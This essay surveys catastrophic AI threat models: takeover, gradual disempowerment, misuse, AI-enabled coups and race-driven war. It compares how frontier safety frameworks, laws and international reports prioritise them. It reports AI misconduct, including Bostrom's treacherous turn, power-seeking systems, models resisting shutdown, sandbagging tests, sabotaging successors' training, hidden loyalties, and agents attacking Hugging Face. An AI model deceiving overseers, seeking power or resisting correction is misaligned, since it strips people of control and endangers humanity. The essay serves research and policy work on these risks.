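# Building agreement among researchers on which catastrophic AI threat models to prioritise

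## Threat models and the kinds of agreement researchers seek

Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) studies how AI systems, or people using them, could cause harm on a very large scale. Authors set different thresholds for that scale. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at harms such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The term "existential catastrophe" is narrower and means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Many leading researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but they give very different accounts of how, and these accounts shape what they study and which laws they support.

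A threat model sets out the causes and steps that could lead from AI to a given disaster. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines the term as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. One threat model can contain many risk pathways, each an ordered chain of events from an AI capability or failure to the harm. Chin writes each chain as a hazard (a model that can help design pathogens), an event (someone releases a pathogen) and a consequence (mass death). Safety engineers draw similar chains as fault trees and event trees. A portfolio is a set of threat models that a field works on together, with a share of the effort for each.

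### Categories, scenarios and bare numbers

"Cyber" is a standard heading in the risk policies of the companies that build the most capable AI models, but it doesn't specify who would attack, by what means, or how an intrusion would grow into a catastrophe. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) is much more specific. It describes a threat from AI agents in military hands to the infrastructure on which a society runs. Another threat model under the same heading might have a criminal gang renting access to a commercial model and using it to find flaws in hospital software. The model's developer could hinder the gang by checking who its customers are, but that check would do nothing about an armed force that runs its own agent. Better-defended power grids or an agreement between states would matter more there.

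A probability of doom on its own leaves out even more. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. Both remarks appear in *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. MIRI also argues for a mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Without a mechanism, a reader could not work out from these figures what to build, test or forbid.

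The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith attached a number to a chain of claims instead. In the summary that *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) gives, there are six:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and that understand how power works.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that would not seek power against their makers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
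4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim given the ones before it and multiplied them, which gave about 5% by 2070. He would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios that break his assumptions. Anyone who disagrees with the total can point to the claim they reject. The reviewers still found the argument hard to turn into concrete research questions, because Carlsmith does not explain how developers would come to build such systems.

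The phrase "threat model" also has two uses, which people sometimes mix in one conversation. In Christiano's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), a questioner asked why so few concrete threat models had been written down, meaning individual scenarios. Christiano answered that he thought of a threat model as each person's own picture of the whole space of threats. Another participant sided with the questioner, noting that computer security analysts use the term for one set of capabilities that an attacker might have. People can compare lists of threat models only in the narrower sense, because in the wider sense each person has just one. Chin avoids the phrase "threat modelling" because it implies an attacker, and some AI catastrophes would not have one.

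### The main rivals

The oldest of the well-known accounts is sudden takeover. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough, a pattern he named the treacherous turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and his colleagues there attribute the speed of the takeover to feedback. In their account, an AI that improves its own design gets better at improving it and soon surpasses people in every field. Its makers have failed to give it the goals they intended, so it treats people as obstacles to the goals it has. Chin notes that writers in this tradition seldom explain how extinction would physically happen, since they regard it as the default outcome whatever the method.

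Christiano thought failure would probably not look like this. *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two other scenarios. In the first, "going out with a whimper", trial-and-error training makes AI very good at achieving measurable goals, such as lower reported crime or higher profit on paper, and society increasingly pursues those measures until human intentions no longer determine its direction. In the second, "going out with a bang", training also produces systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. These systems remain useful until a war, disaster or cyberattack sets off a cascade of automation failures from which people cannot recover. Christiano added that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, which is a reason to judge a threat model by its mechanism rather than the details of one pathway.

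*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence as AI replaces their work, even without a jump in capability or an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because they depend on people's work. In the US, labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product, and consumer spending, which wages largely fund, makes up about 70%. If AI replaced workers, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, and firms could use their growing wealth to press for still more replacement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence.

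Misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks starts with a person who already wants to do harm. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to several targets in the United States, killing five people and infecting 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had highly sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, dry and store the spores. Researchers fear that AI will give that knowledge to people who lack it, and they call the resulting increase in ability uplift. The studies Chin reviewed disagreed on how much uplift language models alone already gave. A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and in theory AI agents could carry one out with no person involved.

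A small group might also use AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. The 2025 report *AI-enabled coups* describes three ways a leader could do without them. The leader could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person, plant hidden loyalties in AI systems that each generation builds into the next, or keep the strongest systems for a few insiders.

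Finally, a race to build advanced AI could end in war. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may fear losing power permanently and attack first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a racing state can avoid this danger only if its adversaries do not understand the stakes, do not know about the project, or believe they can still win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that war could also start by accident, because a race would make states less sure of the balance of power and encourage them to automate nuclear decisions.

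These accounts overlap more than the word "rivals" suggests. Both papers on the race also list loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, among its likely results. Christiano's "whimper" can lead to his "bang". Bales treats the interaction between harms as the threat model itself, with disinformation, concentrated wealth and other harms worsening one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. Researchers also sometimes move from one account to another. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote in 2025 that his default scenario used to resemble Christiano's and that he had come to expect a different one.

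### Five things to agree on

People who call for consensus on threat models may mean agreement on any of five questions: which threat models belong on the list, what steps each would involve, how likely each is, which should take priority, and what to do about them. Researchers who agree on one of these questions may still disagree on the others.

A list of threat models is probably the easiest kind of agreement to reach, because researchers can include a threat model without committing to the view that it is likely. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by AI, takeover by whoever controls the AI, and new destructive technologies as separate challenges. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* describes a project that starts with a list and aims for consensus on the pathways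 and assumptions behind it. According to the post, researchers often talk past each other because they have different threat models in mind and do not say so.

Two people can worry about the same threat on the list and still disagree about how it would unfold. MIRI and Christiano both fear that AI systems with the wrong goals will end human control. MIRI expects the first superintelligence to be dangerous almost as soon as it exists, so its makers must succeed on the first critical try. In Christiano's second story, many AI systems are already at work throughout the economy, people have seen some of them fail, and recovery is impossible because people depend on them. His story leaves time to learn from small failures and gives a reason to limit dependence, while MIRI's offers very little of either.

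Comparing probability estimates can be misleading when they answer different questions. Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk by 2070 from one kind of power-seeking AI, while the 90% from MIRI's leaders assumes no strong response from governments and has no such date. Some of the gap would remain if both answered the same question, but the two figures don't show how much.

The opposite error is to mistake matching numbers for agreement. Suppose two researchers each put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%. A survey that collected only this number would record them as agreeing. But one expects a terrorist group to make a pandemic pathogen with AI help, so she wants developers to test models for biological uplift and screen their users, and governments to prepare for outbreaks. The other expects gradual disempowerment, so he wants ways to measure how much influence people still have,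 research on how large numbers of AI systems interact, and laws that protect human influence. If every model refused every question about pathogens, she would lower her estimate a good deal, but he would have no reason to change his.

Something similar happens among people who worry about superintelligence. MIRI holds that developers do not know how to give such a system the right goals. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to develop, whether or not the AI goes rogue. He therefore thinks that much alignment work, even when well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

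Researchers can agree on countermeasures even when they agree on little else. *AI-enabled coups* recommends audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, and security against tampering by insiders, and argues that the same steps help against a takeover by AI. People who disagree about whether coups or AI takeover is the bigger threat could support all three. For other pairs of threats, a measure against one can make the other worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives the example of surveillance against terrorists, where a government could gradually extend to everyone the monitoring that would catch a lone attacker.

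### Why priority is more than probability

A likely threat can still be a poor choice for the next researcher or the next million dollars. The usual estimate of priority multiplies the probability of the catastrophe, its severity, and the fraction of the risk that one more unit of effort would remove. That fraction depends on tractability (the extent to which effort helps) and neglect (how few people already work on the threat).

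An invented example shows how much neglect can matter. Threat A has a probability of 10% and 1,000 people working on it, while threat B has a probability of 2% and 20 people. The two are equally severe and equally tractable, and a newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working on the threat. The newcomer is then worth 0.10/1,000, or 0.0001, on A and 0.02/20, or 0.001, on B, which is ten times as much even though B is less likely. This result depends mainly on the assumption of diminishing returns. The advantage disappears if progress on B depends on a breakthrough that a twenty-first person would not make more likely.

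How severe a threat seems depends on which outcomes one cares about most. An attack that killed five million people would be a catastrophe by Chin's threshold, but someone who cares mainly about extinction would give it far less weight than a small chance of permanent disempowerment. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls war the biggest of the misuse threats partly because of its severity and partly because the routes from new weapons to large-scale damage are plausible and clear.

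The case for prioritising gradual disempowerment is weakest on tractability. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Chin explains that this is partly because the hazard is generally capable AI, which most people want, so measures have to come later, in how society absorbs it. Some readers will see this as a reason to work on something else, and others as a reason to fund the first serious attempts.

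Threats also affect one another's priority. *AI-enabled coups* claims that even if a takeover by people were only a tenth as bad as a takeover by AI, work on coups would be worthwhile because it is neglected. A commenter on the post objected that preventing coups could do harm. In the commenter's example, a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value, an AI takeover destroys all of it, and the first prevents the second. Without a coup, the expected loss equals the probability of an AI takeover, so a coup would be the better outcome whenever that probability exceeds 10%.

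The weak premise is that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as it is to replace a good outcome. Another participant replied that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to hand that power over. If it does, alignment was probably going well and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway, so the coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have seized control. The same participant granted that the answer depends on the measure, since a government that demands alignment audits because it fears a coup lowers both risks, while other protections against coups could make an AI takeover more likely.

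## The priorities already set by companies, laws and international reports

Companies and lawmakers have already had to choose which threat models get formal attention. Their documents mostly list the same few: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. Some also list manipulation. Gradual disempowerment, AI-enabled coups and war between racing states rarely appear as separate threats.

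Developers of the most capable models publish policies, called frontier safety frameworks, that set out which severe risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Twelve companies published these frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in 2024. The companies choose the threats themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

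### What four developers track

OpenAI's tracked categories, the areas it watches most closely, are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can run the whole process through laboratory equipment without people. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

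OpenAI makes a risk a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. The risk must have a plausible causal path to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capabilities that lead to that harm. The harm must be severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

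Which risks get priority depends heavily on whether they can be measured. A company can test whether a model troubleshoots laboratory work, but testing one model before release would not detect gradual disempowerment, which happens to a whole society. Gradual disempowerment would probably fail the measurability criterion however likely it was. OpenAI gives a lower status, "research category", to five further areas, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its tendency to underperform on purpose in tests. OpenAI kept self-replication out of the higher tier because the threat model was not mature enough, so the two tiers partly reflect how far research has progressed.

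Severity alone does not determine which threats OpenAI prioritises. A nuclear weapon could easily cause harm that the company would class as severe, yet in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats down to a research category. It reasoned that a bomb requires fissile material and classified expertise, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to classified information. OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework, because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole.

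The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists and produce a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19. The third threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes positions, such as where it could sabotage the training or safety testing of its successors.

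The fourth concerns AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers this easier to assess than the other fields and expects that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. The threshold would be met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looked set to accelerate further.

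None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy concerns cyberattacks, although OpenAI tracks them. Anthropic keeps the policy narrow on purpose. It reserves "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal duties in separate documents. The policy is not a full list of the company's concerns, and cyber risk is prominent in its advice to lawmakers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber risk with biological risk, loss of control and automated research, on the grounds that AI models can now find critical software flaws at large scale. When Anthropic (2026) proposed obligations for developers in June, offensive cyber operations were again one of the four risk categories.

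The policy also contains a safeguard against coups, although a coup is not one of its thresholds. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers show that no insider, including the chief executive, could use their models to cause a catastrophe. *AI-enabled coups* called for similar protection against insiders.

Google DeepMind and Meta again made different choices. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares both companies' frameworks with European requirements. DeepMind's September 2025 framework has thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. DeepMind added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.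 When DeepMind published its first framework in 2024, it said early research suggested that the fields it had chosen were the most likely sources of severe harm from future models.

Meta's July 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control. Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and assessed whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. This approach suits misuse better than threats that come from the model itself.

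Companies that list the same risk may still set different thresholds for it, because they describe most thresholds in words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that only one of OpenAI's thresholds, the Critical level for AI research, was more quantitative than the rest. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The institute found no clear mapping from OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests or scores.

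### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that independent experts drafted for the EU's AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must always assess four "specified systemic risks": CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks themselves, through a structured process that considers what a model can do, how it tends to behave and what its surroundings let it do.

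Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it could significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code does not set a minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, does set numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

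- by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
- by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, in a person, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" matter more than the numbers in the definition. Gradual disempowerment could affect everyone alive and still fall outside the definition, because the harm need not come from any one incident.

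New York's RAISE Act began with a somewhat higher threshold. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from CBRN weapons or from crimes that an AI model commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

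Because of these laws, some companies now have two lists of priority threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and said that its older framework remained the foundation for its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had considered and left out a year earlier. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Most of the framework's levels for loss of control are also exploratory. Anthropic also has a separate framework for SB 53, and that framework adds cyber offence to the threats in its scaling policy.

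| Document | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Tracked | Tracked | Left out | Mostly research categories | Tracked | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Included | Included | Exploratory | Included, partly exploratory | Part of loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
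| Anthropic, scaling policy | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold for misaligned AI | Threshold | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Exploratory | Threshold | No figure |
| Meta, July 2025 | Included | Included | Left out | Left out | Left out | No figure |
| EU Code | Required | Required | Required | Required | No separate category | No figure |
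| SB 53 | Included | Included | Left out | Included | Left out | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |

### How well the frameworks identify risks

A company's list of threats reveals little about how it would find threats missing from the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

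Risk identification had the lowest median score of the four areas examined, at 16%. It covers classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones, and risk modelling (working out how a risk would turn into harm). Most companies scored near zero on commitments to search for unknown risks. They tended to work from fixed categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, with no process for noticing threats outside them.

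Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 47% for risk identification, about three times the median in each case. A typical company could therefore make up much of its shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one competitor has already made. The rest may be harder to make up, because researchers have not agreed on a method for risk modelling.

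These percentages should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses developers, and one of them led the earlier work that produced the benchmark. They scored whether companies had made written commitments, and they acknowledge that practice may differ and that scoring involved judgement. A company could do excellent threat modelling in private and still score badly. The finding about unknown risks is more reliable than the exact scores, because a reader can check whether a policy describes a search for such risks.

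Some developers now publish more of their reasoning outside the frameworks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a threat model for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, lists specific pathways and bases its assessment on eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Critics can dispute either claim separately, as they can with the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

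There is less agreement on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations if others do not. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a rather negative first reaction, mainly because the company had dropped its commitment to pause. It also notes that Anthropic was not lowering any existing safeguard. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if doing so does not meaningfully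 raise the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's.

### The international reports

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers a wider range of threats because its purpose is to summarise the evidence for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. It sorts risks into malicious use (such as biological weapons), malfunctions (such as loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and human autonomy).

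The report describes what the evidence supports and records where experts disagree, most sharply over how likely loss of control is. Its writers did not vote on disputed questions or rank the threats, so governments get a shared account of which dangers researchers take seriously but have to decide for themselves which comes first.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from American AI companies and Chinese universities. The organisers drafted a list of research topics, took comments from participants and looked for topics with broad support. They grouped the topics under assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment.

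Despite its title, the document does not rank the threats. Its signatories agreed on work worth doing, such as better ways of monitoring AI agents, which people with different threat models can support. A search for topics with broad support is more likely to include general-purpose tools than research that matters for only one disputed threat.

### Money and staff

The best-known figures on who pays for safety research are partial and somewhat old. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2023 that the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had spent about $336 million on AI safety since it began. About $46 million of that was for 2023, which probably made it the largest funder in the field. In 2025 McAleese estimated that the field had roughly 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in other roles.

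The funding figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, and neither estimate breaks down spending by threat model. They still suggest how a few people could set priorities without any formal agreement. If one foundation supplies much of the money outside the companies, its grant-makers' view of the main threats will influence what many separate groups study. Researchers who depend on that money also have a reason to describe their work in terms the grant-makers recognise.

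### Independent judgement or copying

Twelve companies and several governments have produced similar lists, but they did not work independently, so the similarity is weaker evidence for the lists than it would otherwise be. OpenAI states that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria, and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. It also credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, with introducing the idea of a responsible scaling policy.

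Companies and regulators have also influenced each other. Anthropic says the frameworks that the EU Code requires build on its own policy. In the other direction, OpenAI's governance framework defines cyber offence and CBRN risk in nearly the same words as the Code, and its definition of loss of control includes California's list of crimes. Some people worked on several of the documents. Bengio chaired the international report and one of the groups that drafted the Code, and helped lead the work on the Singapore Consensus.

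Suppose ten organisations estimate how serious a threat is, all with about the same accuracy, and the correlation between any two organisations' errors is 0.6. Their average is then only as precise as the average of about 1.6 independent estimates (10/(1 + 9 × 0.6)). Nobody has measured the real correlation, but ten documents that borrow from one another deserve less weight than ten separate investigations.

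Still, much of what companies say they have borrowed is form, such as thresholds, criteria and types of report. A company can copy the idea of a threshold but decide for itself what to apply it to. OpenAI and DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation within five months. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks, while Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for them, and the two companies gave different reasons for the scope they chose.

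Events can also push companies in the same direction without any copying. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI needed an approach beyond its current framework and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. Another developer with the same experience might well reach similar conclusions by itself.

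The companies' lists seem to overlap because they follow a common template, which companies have adjusted by their own judgement. The legal categories have since made the lists more alike. Biological weapons are probably on every list both because the possible harm is enormous and because a developer has convenient ways to reduce the risk, such as testing for the relevant knowledge, refusing requests and screening customers. A single developer has no such obvious set of measures for slower or more political threats.

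That makes it hard to interpret what the lists leave out. A company may omit a threat because it thinks the threat unlikely, because it cannot test for it, or because it thinks someone else should deal with it. OpenAI said it left out nuclear weapons because it could not test for that threat, and persuasion partly because it thought others should deal with it. None of the four developers lists the concentration of power as a separate threat, although experts in a Delphi study (an anonymous survey in rounds) ranked it highly. The omission is weak evidence of how likely the companies' researchers think that threat is.

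## Arguments for and against a shared portfolio

Companies and lawmakers built their lists of threats piecemeal, and the lists leave out many threats that a single developer cannot test for alone. Supporters of a shared portfolio expect it to help researchers miss fewer threats and waste less work. Opponents answer that researchers in a young field learn from their disagreements, and that an agreed list could entrench early mistakes.

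### The case for agreement

The argument for a shared portfolio begins with how few people set the field's direction. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of existential risk research, Cremer and Kemp (2021) observed that most of the field worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with money from a handful of very rich donors. They also thought the field's best-known writings shared the moral view that a technologically advanced future could hold enormous value, that losing it would be a catastrophe, and that preventing the loss is an overwhelming duty. The field has grown since 2021, but people who train in the same places and apply to the same grant-makers are still likely to make the same mistakes.

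Shared mistakes are much more dangerous than separate ones. Suppose five research groups each have a 30% chance of overlooking a real threat. If their oversights are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if the groups share an assumption that has a 20% chance of making all of them miss the threat, and each otherwise has an independent 12.5% chance of missing it, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 20%, even though each group's own chance is still 30%.

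Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's main texts made such an assumption by treating the development of dangerous technology as close to unstoppable. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, for example, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted that slowing AI could reduce the risk, but recommended research on building it safely. If the assumption was wrong, many groups neglected the same policies for the same reason. The assumption is probably less common now, since MIRI, for one, wants governments to respond aggressively.

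If every group overlooks a threat, nobody studies it, so nobody produces the evidence that would justify adding it to a priority list. The omission can last a long time even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

The choice of threat model also changes what counts as useful work. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes asking, for each threat model, whether alignment helps at all, and if so, what kind is needed and how accurate and robust it must be. It also proposes asking whether the AI application favours attackers or defenders. An AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would do much to prevent AI takeover, but it could also make a coup easier or speed up gradual disempowerment. A field that funded only work on AI takeover could therefore solve that problem and leave the other two unchanged or worse.

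The last step in the argument is that policymakers may discount a field whose researchers seem unable to agree on what the problem is. An official who hears one witness warn of extinction by superintelligence and another of a slow loss of political influence might conclude that neither knows what to fear. The Existential Risk Observatory claims in its post that policymakers and the public are even more confused about threat models than researchers are, and that this confusion does significant damage. *Solving the Right Problem*, its joint project with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, starts from the related complaint that nobody has produced a consolidated overview of existential threat models.

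The claim that disagreement does damage is the author's own impression, and legislation so far is some evidence against it. The European Union, California and New York all adopted rules while researchers disagreed, by listing several threats. Disagreement may have weakened or delayed those rules, but it did not prevent them.

The argument from shared mistakes supports involving people who reject the groups' shared assumption, not agreement alone. A common portfolio reduces correlated error only if those people help to write it. If the same five groups negotiated one among themselves, they would keep the assumption, and the result would carry more authority than any one group's list.

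### What a compromise could save

An invented example shows what a funder could gain by combining two views. The funder divides a budget among AI takeover, engineered pandemics and gradual disempowerment. Each threat has a weight, w, for how much good work on it could do, and receives a share of the budget, b. The total benefit is

w₁√b₁ + w₂√b₂ + w₃√b₃, where b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1.

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since four times the money does only twice as much good. Under this formula, the best share for each threat is proportional to the square of its weight.

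One group of researchers gives three threats weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another group weights them equally. The funder can follow either group or average their weights, which gives about 0.52, 0.27 and 0.22.

| Weights the funder uses | Takeover | Pandemics | Disempowerment | Loss if 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 is right | Loss if equal weights are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 91% | 7% | 2% | None | 21% |
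| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 21% | None |
| Average of the two | 69% | 18% | 12% | 4% | 7% |

The losses are shares of the benefit that the best possible budget would have achieved. For example, if equal weights are right, the best budget achieves 0.577, while a budget based on the first group's weights achieves 0.454, which is 21% less. A funder who follows the average loses 4% or 7%, depending on who is right, and so accepts a small loss in either case to avoid a large one.

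This result depends on diminishing returns. If benefit rose in direct proportion to spending, the first group would put all the money into takeover. The second group would not object, because with equal weights every way of dividing the money would be equally good. The funder would then gain nothing from a compromise. Spreading the money could do harm if work on a threat achieved little below some minimum level of funding.

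Both views must also be credible. Of the three plans in the table, the average has the lowest expected percentage loss only if the chance that equal weights are right is between about 23% and 71%. A funder who thinks that chance is 5% should move only slightly towards equal weights. Otherwise anyone could claim a large part of the budget by proposing an extreme set of weights.

### Why a community should divide its work

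The best-known argument for scientific disagreement applies even when everyone is rational and well informed. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of scientists could do worse because each member followed the evidence. He imagined European chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of combustion and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. When an experiment lowers the probability of the old theory from 0.51 to 0.49, every rational chemist changes sides. Each has behaved sensibly, but the community is badly run if it puts all its effort into a theory with a 51% chance of being true.

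Kitcher developed the point with an example in which chemists want to discover the structure of a molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so all the chemists use them. But only model-building would have worked, so they have not found the structure.

He gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly. With n people, the chance is p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how fast effort pays off. He assumed for simplicity that at most one method can work. If N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is

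n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and the two methods have limits of 60% and 30%. If everyone uses the better method, the community has a 52% chance of success. The best division puts 13 chemists on the better method and seven on the other, which raises the chance to 59%, even though the second method is only half as promising.

Kitcher then showed that scientists might divide themselves between methods without any plan. If a prize goes to whoever finds the structure, a chemist may choose the less promising method because fewer rivals are using it. In the example, the chemists would stop switching once 18 were using the better method and two the other, which gives a 56% chance of success. Competition for the prize therefore moves the community about halfway to the best division. An opponent of a shared portfolio can argue that researchers looking for neglected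 problems already spread themselves out in this way, and that an official ranking would only draw them back to the highest-ranked problems.

Kitcher's other results are more favourable to planning. Some methods achieve almost nothing until enough people use them, so nobody gains by switching first, and a large community of ambitious scientists can get stuck on one method. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole team at once. A funder could do the same for a threat model that nobody studies by paying for ten researchers together instead of waiting for a first volunteer. This is an argument against everyone working on the same thing, and a portfolio is one way to prevent that.

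His model also shows when a community should concentrate its effort. For two rival theories, division is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

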